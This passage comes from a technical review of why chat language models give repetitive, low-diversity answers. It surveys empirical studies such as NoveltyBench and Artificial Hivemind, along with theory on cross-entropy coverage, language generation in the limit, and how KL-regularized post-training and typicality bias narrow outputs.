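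Most models scored much lower than GPT-5. The study's statistical model estimates that the average chat model scores 940 when it answers from memory, less than a third of the score for search. When the researchers added passages from the top 20 search results to the prompt, the average rose to about 1,600.

The models date from November 2022 to August 2025, and newer versions generally produced more varied claims in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved most over their predecessors. This increase in diversity seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that answers from the same model became more alike on most measures between 2024 and 2026, but they studied other models and compared whole answers rather than claims. The choice of measure also matters. When the Copenhagen-led team scored its own data by average embedding similarity, most of the increase over time disappeared,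 along with the effects of model size and added search results.

Larger models were less diverse. Without search results, the estimated effective number was about 1,130 for models with up to 8 billion parameters, 910 for medium-sized models and 724 for those with at least 27 billion. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same well-known claims. However, all 27 models had been post-trained, and base models have shown the opposite pattern.

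Errors may also explain part of the size effect. The study counts different claims without checking whether they are true, so a small model that invents facts can score higher than a large one that gets them right. False claims on web pages can raise their scores in the same way. The study recommends considering diversity together with factual accuracy.

In the study's one check against a reference text, the researchers counted only those claims about national topics from eight countries that also appeared in Wikipedia. For five countries, the models' claims covered the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one, and for no country was the reverse true. This may reflect how much English text the models saw in training, but the requests were also in English, which could have the same effect.

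Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, report a similar result for explanations and lines of reasoning as well as answers. In the two domains they tested, frontier models often gave only a small, standard selection of the many valid possibilities.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) had 20 models answer each of 1,100 prompts ten times at a temperature of 1. Each prompt had many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT.

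Two answers counted as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names counted as a repeat. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix, so small differences between models may not mean much.

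They also computed a usefulness score that takes quality into account:

U = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) · Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer is p, set at 0.8. A model that gives a perfect answer and then repeats it nine times scores 2.24, while one that gives ten different perfect answers scores 10.

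| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models again gave more varied answers, and the usefulness score helps distinguish useful variety from poor quality. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers but had a lower usefulness score than GPT-4o, so many of its answers must have been poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest usefulness score of all 20 models because its extra variety outweighed the better individual answers of the 27-billion-parameter version. This conclusion depends on how well the reward model that rated quality judges unusual answers.

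Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, to provide a human comparison. They worked or studied at the same institution, so their answers probably varied less than the general public's would, but still varied more than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. The five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would also give the same answer every time, and that someone who wants advice may prefer a consistent adviser.

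They then tried to increase the variety of answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Rewording the prompt or asking for unique answers in the system prompt helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation brought all three models roughly to the level of the human group. The models could produce the other answers but rarely did when each attempt started without the earlier ones. The same approach worked less well for stories. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories from their group and asked for one as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human stories.

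### Agreement between models

*Artificial Hivemind* tests how much more variety a user would get by switching to another model. The study covers more than 70 models and gives detailed results for 25 of them. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

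Newer models score much the same on this measure. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* repeated the within-model test with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using requests for metaphors about 12 topics, and found an average similarity of 0.805.

The same paper disputes what these numbers mean. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request score higher simply because they share a topic. The paper therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, roughly the lower end of the range the original study found between models.

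Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the critics sorted answers into ideas. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but is smaller than it first appeared.

In the original study, the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about 8 different models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. The critics calculate that about 22 of the 25 models would appear if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is closer to the first case, so the models' answers overlap but remain distinguishable.

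Counting ideas directly avoids the problems of embeddings. In the original study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. The critics had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the 2,150 original answers they obtained and in 80% of their own 750. Weaving appeared in 3% of the original answers, so it was one of many rare ideas rather than a second common one. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it a poor guide to how models answer in general.

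It is also possible that people would mostly choose a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to check this against. The critics collected some from crowd workers but discarded them because they suspected a language model had written most of them. But people did vary more than models in Parikh's one-word census, so models do seem to agree with each other in general, even if the river metaphor is weak evidence of it.

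### Tracing the sameness to a training stage

When a developer publishes neither the base model nor the training data, outside researchers can show that a chat model's output is narrow but can't determine which training stage made it narrow. Two models may give similar answers because they were pretrained on the same web pages, because their developers used similar preference data, or because one was trained on the other's answers. *Artificial Hivemind* lists several of these possibilities without identifying the cause. Researchers can't always identify the stage even when the base model is available. D K and Hatzel had access to the Olmo 3 base model but left it out of their study because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit.

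Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using only five prompts. 11 words occur in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between the models. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians.

These words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, so the models can't simply be repeating what they saw most often in pretraining. But Hamilton and Mimno found the words in preference data that all current models have probably used. Stories with these words are a small minority even in post-training data, where many of the other stories feature copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when a powerful training method amplifies it.

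The evidence comes from matching words between stories and datasets. Confirming the cause would require training the same base model with and without the lighthouse stories. That experiment could also show whether removing them makes the output more varied or just makes a different story the most common one.

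## What theory says next-token training does to diversity

Studies of finished chat models rarely show which training stage made their answers so alike, but researchers can use theory to work out what next-token training alone should do to diversity. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would preserve all the diversity in the training data. How much it preserves with limited data and models is still an open question.

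### Why cross-entropy favours covering the data

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives every continuation the probability it has in the data. Samples from a model that reached this minimum would be as varied as the training text and have the same imbalances. If most training passages that name a tree name an oak, most samples that name a tree would also name an oak.

The loss also penalizes a model for ruling out rare continuations. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that gave zero probability to something in its training data would have an infinite loss, so training keeps the probability of everything in that data above zero. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses the loss on human documents as its measure of diversity, because a model can reach a low loss only by covering most of what people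 write.

The protection is weaker for rarer continuations. Suppose a continuation follows some opening 1% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The loss on each occurrence is then 13.8 instead of 4.6, but the average loss rises by only about 0.08. If the continuation occurs once in 10,000 times, giving it the same one-in-a-million probability raises the average loss by less than 0.0004. Correcting the probability of any single rare continuation therefore reduces the average loss very little.

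### Limited data and limited models

A training corpus is only a sample of what people could have written, and the loss does not penalise a model for leaving out a rare answer that the sample misses. The model may still produce that answer by generalising from similar ones, but the loss does not guarantee it.

More training data helps slowly because language has so many rare items. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The share of a training sample made up of items that occur only once estimates the total probability of items the sample missed. Cao and colleagues use a classic result that this share shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1) for m training tokens. They measured an α of about 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code, so ten times as much data reduces the share by about 21% for stories and 54% for code.

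When a model lacks the capacity to fit the data everywhere, by contrast, its errors should make it too broad rather than too narrow, because cross-entropy is mode-covering. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of error low precision, when much of the model's output is implausible, and low recall, when the model misses much of what the data contain. Grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at most points in a text, but the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, gives every token some probability. If unacceptable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, only about 37% of 1,000-token texts will avoid them all.

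### Errors that add up over a long text

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of each new word rose as GPT-2 and an older kind of network wrote longer texts. In an ideal model, it would stay level. If a model's KL divergence from the data is ε, its entropy at token t can differ from its loss by up to roughly ε + √(εt). With ε at 0.01, this limit is 0.11 at the first token and 3.2 at the thousandth, enough to multiply the effective number of next tokens by 24. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes from the same theory that even a small cross-entropy may give little control over long texts.

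Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models avoid the problem. Base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On both kinds of prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. On code, larger models did moderately better. Their explanation is that a model occasionally produces a token it saw only once in training, and then has little experience of how to continue. If the error shrinks as slowly as their theory predicts for stories, reducing it tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.

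This added randomness makes text less coherent, and the usual fixes, top-p sampling and low temperatures, reduce diversity. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning also lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models end up with too little entropy. They prove that one could correct the entropy without raising the loss, given an accurate predictor of how uncertain the rest of a text will be, but their procedure is impractical. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem either. In a simplified case that Verine and colleagues analysed, recall falls once the temperature passes a certain point.

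These results seem to conflict with Wu and Farnia's finding that samples from base models are less varied than the training text. Both studies included Pythia models, which Cao and colleagues found too random. Text length may explain part of the difference, because Wu and Farnia used continuations of at most 64 tokens and the excess entropy grows with length. Nonsense also raises token entropy, so a model can choose tokens too randomly and still produce fewer kinds of content than its corpus contains.

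### The coverage profile

Someone who draws many samples mainly needs good answers to have enough probability to turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when next-token training achieves this. Their measure, the coverage profile, compares an answer's probability in the data, q(y | x), with its probability under the model, p(y | x):

Cov(N) = the probability that q(y | x) / p(y | x) ≥ N, for a prompt x and answer y from the data

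Cov(N) is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so lower values are better. The table shows Cov(N) for three models on a prompt whose answers are ten equally common names. The lopsided model gives one name a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The narrow model gives five names 0.2 each. The sloppy model gives all ten names 0.05 each and the remaining 0.5 to nonsense.

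| | Cov(2) | Cov(10) | Cov(100) | KL divergence, data to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Narrow model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Sloppy model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Drawing more samples can make up for the flaws of the lopsided and sloppy models, but it will never produce the names the narrow model lacks.

Chen and colleagues connect this measure to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the success rate is pass@N. They prove one result in each direction:

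- **Good coverage is enough.** If Cov(M) is at most 0.5, then with at least 2M · ln(1/ε) samples, best-of-N does at most Cov(M) + ε worse than a single answer from the data. For the lopsided model, 102 samples bring the shortfall down to at most 0.01.
- **Poor coverage hurts on some task.** For any model and any N, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov(2N). For the lopsided model and five samples, that is 0.45. One such task accepts every name except the model's favourite. An answer from the data succeeds 90% of the time, and the best of five samples succeeds 38% of the time.

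The guarantee is only for one good answer, so it does not ensure that a user gets ten different names. It also depends on the share of correct answers in the data. If only 10% are correct, a coverage value of ε can become an error rate of 10ε.

### What a low loss says about coverage

A model with a small KL divergence from the data must have reasonable coverage. Chen and colleagues give the bound:

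Cov(N) ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

With a divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and N = 1,000, the bound is 2 / 5.91, or 0.34. This means that at most 34% of the data's answers are less likely under the model than in the data by a factor of 1,000 or more. Lowering the bound to 0.1 at the same divergence would require an N of about 1.3 billion.

For long answers the bound is often uninformative, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which raises the bound to 1.69, and a share can never exceed 1 anyway. Chen and colleagues prove that the divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the answer even for a very simple class of models.

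The true coverage can be much better than the bound, as their example of a biased coin shows. Suppose the coin lands heads with a probability of 0.001 and a model learns from 500 flips. There is a 61% chance that none of them lands heads, in which case the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero and has infinite KL divergence. But heads make up only 0.1% of all flips, so Cov(N) is 0.001 for every N. With many more flips, the estimate is very likely to be at least half the true value, so coverage is good then too.

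The first model will never produce heads, however many samples we draw. This loss of diversity is small only because the example has a single rare outcome. If a prompt had 1,000 equally likely answers, 500 training examples would miss about 61% of them, and a model that could only memorise would never produce any of the missing ones.

### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* covers the general case. Leaving out constants, a model that fits n training examples as well as possible satisfies:

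Cov(N) ≤ A / (n · ln N) + B / n

A and B measure how many different distributions the class of models can express. A counts fine differences between them, while B counts only differences large enough to change an answer's probability by a factor on the order of a power of N. Neither term depends directly on the answer's length, and both shrink or stay the same as N grows. Chen and colleagues describe this by saying that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

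This happens because training picks the model that gives the training examples the highest total log-probability. When a model gives an example 1/1,000 of its true probability, it scores 6.9 nats lower on that example than the true distribution would. To be picked, a model that does this on many examples would have to make up the difference on the rest, which Chen and colleagues show is very improbable. Coverage counts each badly predicted answer once, however badly the model predicts it, whereas a few extreme cases can dominate the average loss.

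Researchers tested the effect of path length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish, and 6% of them belonged to two classes that were too hard to learn from the available examples. At the end of training, KL divergence increased in proportion to path length, but coverage was about the same at all three lengths.

### When a lower loss makes coverage worse

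In a second experiment, coverage got worse while the loss was still improving. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training answer was one of them. In one class of graphs, a rule based on odd and even numbers picked the path. In a second class the rule made the opposite choices, and in a third the path was random. Chen and colleagues first trained a model on equal shares of the three classes, then continued training with the same loss on a mixture of 90% from the first class and 10% from the second. In principle the model could identify a graph's class from the graph itself, but this was too hard for it at that stage.

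KL divergence fell throughout this second stage. Coverage improved at first, then declined as the model shifted probability towards the more common rule. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the model cannot tell the classes apart and chooses only between the two rules.

| | Average loss | Correct on first attempt | Correct within five attempts |
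|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for both rules | 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 90% for the common rule, 10% for the rare one | 0.33 | 82% | 94% |

The second model predicts better on average and is right more often on the first attempt. But it is worse for someone who can check five answers, because it seldom uses the rare rule. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a model that cannot distinguish the prompts that need the rare answer will give that answer little probability.

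### Assumptions and proposed remedies

The main theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, which no real model does for all human writing. Without this assumption, coverage can depend on how far the best available model is from the data. The theory also splits every text into a prompt and an answer and uses the same kinds of prompt before and after post-training, so it resembles supervised fine-tuning more than pretraining. It treats answers that differ only in wording as different, which can make coverage look worse than it is for a user who only needs the right result.

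Developers also can't measure the coverage profile directly, because they don't know the true probability of a text. Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing between saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, by comparing them with each other. For each pair, they calculate the share of held-out examples to which the second checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the first. A checkpoint's score is its highest share across all the others, and the method chooses the checkpoint with the lowest score. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this way had higher pass@N than those chosen for the lowest KL divergence.

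Another remedy is to rescale the training updates. For some prompts, the size of an update grows with the length of the answer, so training needs small steps to stay stable, and the model learns other prompts too slowly. For simplified models that learn only how to weigh a fixed set of features, Chen and colleagues prove that dividing each update by roughly its own size removes this dependence on length. They speculate that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, has a similar benefit because it also rescales its updates.

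According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), it is unclear whether a base model's good coverage persists once reinforcement learning begins to change the model.

### Generating from examples alone

Another line of theory studies what any algorithm could learn from examples, without using probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each string, the algorithm must produce a new one from the same language. It gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

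Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 had shown that for most lists of interest, no algorithm can identify the adversary's language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still generate valid strings for every list. Their algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and moves towards the smaller ones. Strings from a small enough candidate are valid whichever larger candidate is the true language.

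An example with numbers in place of text shows how much this caution can limit output. Suppose one candidate is the set of all positive whole numbers, and each of the others is a set L(n) containing the numbers from 1 to n and all powers of two. Whatever the adversary has revealed so far fits into some L(n), so the algorithm can never rule out all of these sparse sets. An unused power of two is always a safe answer because every candidate contains it. But if the true set is all positive whole numbers, the powers of two make up only 10 of the first 1,000 and 20 of the first million.

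Early on, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm still produces invalid strings, which they compare to hallucination. Later its output narrows, which they compare to mode collapse. They leave open whether an algorithm must give up breadth to be valid.

### When full breadth is impossible

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that a generator often can't reach the point where it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen and no others. Whenever the correct language can't be identified from examples within a list of candidate languages, no generator in a broad class can do this for that list. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time. The result also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary.

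In the number example, the adversary can first reveal the members of one L(n). A successful generator must eventually settle on exactly that set. The adversary then reveals more numbers, as if the true set were a larger L(n), and waits for the generator to settle again. If this repeats forever, the adversary reveals every whole number, but the generator is limited to a sparse set infinitely many times.

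Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. If the true set is L(100), learning that 101 is invalid rules out the set of all numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples, a generator can be both valid and fully broad for every list. They suggest that feedback in post-training could serve as negative examples, in which case post-training could limit mode collapse, though it may also cause it.

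The theorem is less informative about real models than its wording suggests, because it depends only on whether a string has nonzero probability. Without truncation, a model with a softmax gives some probability to every string up to its maximum length, so it has breadth in this sense and can always produce invalid text. How much probability the good and bad answers get is what matters in practice.

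### Covering a fixed share of the language

A less demanding goal is to produce a fixed share of the valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, list the strings of the true language in order and measure what share of the first N the algorithm ever produces, as N grows. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can always reveal the first string that neither it nor the algorithm has used. Their algorithm guarantees at least one eighth for every list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to one half.

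In the number example, an algorithm can be broad and still make only finitely many mistakes. When the adversary reveals a power of two, the algorithm responds with an unused power of two. When the adversary reveals any other number, the algorithm responds with the smallest unused number that is not a power of two. If the true set is L(n), the adversary can reveal at most n numbers that are not powers of two, so the algorithm makes at most n mistakes. If the true set is all whole numbers, the algorithm produces about half of them. The general algorithms are more complicated, but they also return to broader candidates from time to time.

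An algorithm can produce a good share of a language overall and still leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists of possible languages, every algorithm that eventually stays valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the true language almost empty. Such a region might be a topic or style that a real model rarely produces. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) shows that when the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed share within every large region can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list and the true language. When the strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as embeddings do, the best algorithm for one possible language may have to do worse on another.

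Allowing errors doesn't necessarily help an algorithm cover more of a language. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever, at a limited rate. For any share up to one half, they construct collections of languages on which no algorithm can cover more than that share, whatever error rate it is allowed. These collections are too large to write out as a list, so the results don't carry over to the earlier setting.

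The game differs from pretraining in several ways. Its adversary may present the examples in the least helpful order, while real text has regularities that a model can learn. The algorithm has unlimited computing power. Most of the theorems also don't establish how many examples it needs, though *Language Generation* (2025) studies this for several standard classes of formal language.

Density also doesn't measure how often each string appears. A model that answered *oak* 95% of the time and occasionally named each of the other trees would eventually cover every tree and have perfect density. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) comes closer to output diversity because it requires the output to contain different groups of strings in about the same proportions as the examples. In the oak case, the model would have to name oaks about as often as the examples do.

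## What theory says post-training keeps of the pretrained distribution

Pretraining gives every possible answer some probability, and post-training changes those probabilities. The optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact formula, and the starting model's probabilities are one of its two factors. SFT's optimum is the distribution of its example answers, which doesn't depend on the starting model.

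### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from a reference model. Let p₀ be the reference model's distribution over answers to a prompt, p the trained model's, and r(y) the reward for answer y. Training maximises:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference, and β determines how much it counts. To find the maximum, define a new distribution p*, with Z as the number that makes its probabilities add up to one:

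p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives:

J(p) = β ln Z − β · KL(p to p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this short proof of a long-known result. DPO is built on the same formula.

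Z cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

p*(a) / p*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.67. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
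| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.09 | almost 0 |

The odds between the two correct answers are ten to one in every row, so a weaker penalty further lowers the probability of wrong answers without evening out the correct ones. The rare answer's probability still triples, so it takes an average of 11 draws to get it from the optimum, compared with 33 from the reference model.

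If the reference is the base model, this ten-to-one ratio comes from pretraining. But developers often run SFT first and use the resulting model as the reference, in which case the ratio is the one that model has after SFT.

With β at 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e², or about 7.4. If the common answer starts with odds of 10 to 1 and has the higher reward, its odds rise to 74 to 1, and the rare answer's share falls to about 1%. If the rare answer has the higher reward, the common answer's odds fall to 1.35 to 1.

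### Whether the objective itself is narrow

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In their view, this explains why the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes the stronger claim that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability.

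*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make the optimum narrow by construction. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if both were equally likely before RL. The worse answer's probability is still above zero, but too small for it to be sampled in practice.

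The argument that the optimum is narrow is weaker when correct answers earn equal rewards. The optimum then preserves the reference model's imbalance among those answers without adding to it, so it is narrow only if the reference model was already narrow among them.

They also dispute that a mode-covering penalty would fix the problem. Reversing the order of the KL divergence gives a different optimum, but two equally rewarded answers that the reference model can produce keep their original probability ratio. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), by contrast, treats the standard mode-seeking penalty as a neglected cause of diversity loss and proposes other divergences. Both views could be partly right, because the formula describes a perfectly trained model that can represent any distribution, and the order of the divergence matters more for a model that can't.

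GX-Chen and colleagues' proposed correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. In each batch of sampled answers, it takes those above a quality threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, z. Every other good answer y gets the reward:

r̄(y) = r(z) + β (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y))

In the example, the common answer is z, and the rare one's reward rises from 1 to 1.115, just enough to cancel the ten-to-one ratio. Both answers end up with a probability of about 0.5. The correction can't help a good answer that never appears in a batch. It also evens out probability across individual texts, so an idea with many good wordings still gets more probability than an idea with one.

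GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the standard penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most runs it was 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

Output in the standard runs collapsed more than the formula predicts. The optimum should keep the starting ratio of the probabilities of 1 and 2, and it can never make the initially less likely number the more likely one. Something in the training process must have narrowed the output further.

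In a second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model. Two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, left the average number of distinct answers almost unchanged, at 3.96 and 3.88 compared with 4.01 before training. The two versions of MARA reached 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. But variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell by 12% to 15% under all four methods.

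### Preference collapse

When people disagree about which answer is better, one possible goal is for the model's answers to reflect how many people prefer each. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty generally prevents this, even with a perfect reward model. Reward models usually assume that the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b is:

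exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, but the reference model suggests tea ten times as often as coffee. The preference odds for coffee are 1.5, and the reference odds are 0.1. At β = 1, the optimal odds are the product of the two, 0.15, so the model suggests coffee 13% of the time. At β = 0.1, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power before multiplying, and the model suggests coffee 85% of the time. With no penalty, it always suggests coffee. Weakening the penalty therefore reduces the bias inherited from the reference model but eventually exaggerates the majority's preference.

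Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where the reference model is so one-sided that one of the preferences has no effect on the trained model. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model scored the two much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length cause the gap, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If so, two answers that recommend the same drink could also differ enormously in probability, so the comparison doesn't show that the model had lost a point of view.

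One proposal replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimum match the raters' preferences exactly. On the small model OPT-1.3B, this produced unreadable text. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this version reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But the output became less varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and answers became more than twice as long.

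### Typicality bias

The reward itself may also favour answers that the base model already considers likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to psychological research showing that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as the answer's real usefulness u plus a term for how typical it is, measured by its probability under the base model:

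r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

If the base model is also the reference, putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power above 1, which sharpens the distribution. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the ten-to-one ratio between the two correct answers becomes 100 to 1. After training removes the wrong answers, the rarer correct answer has a probability of about 0.01, down from 0.03 in the base model, so finding it takes about 100 draws on average instead of 33.

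Sharpening also favours ideas that have one standard wording. Suppose one joke has a single wording with a probability of 0.20, and another has ten wordings with a probability of 0.03 each. The second joke is more common in the base model, with a total probability of 0.30. Squaring the probability of each wording gives 0.04 for the first joke and a total of 0.009 for the second, so the first becomes more than four times as likely as the second.

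To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful in 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. The estimated α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

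They also used five base models to compare the answers in 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. At this sample size, chance alone could produce the lowest figure. GPT-4 labelled one of these datasets, so the results don't all reflect human taste.

These results support a link between typicality and preference, but they don't establish how much sharpening it causes. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to only about 0.003 on the total. At β = 0.05, this smaller weight gives a power of about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly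 gives 12.4. At β = 0.001, the smaller weight gives a power of almost 4. The same bias could therefore have a negligible or severe effect, depending on β and the scale of the reward.

The theory also suggests that the lost variety may still be present in the model. This possibility motivates verbalized sampling, a method that asks the model for several answers and the probability of each.

### Why SFT follows its examples

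SFT minimises cross-entropy, so with enough data the model moves towards the distribution of the example answers. It should become more varied if those answers came from people who disagreed widely, and narrower if, for example, every answer about trees mentions an oak.

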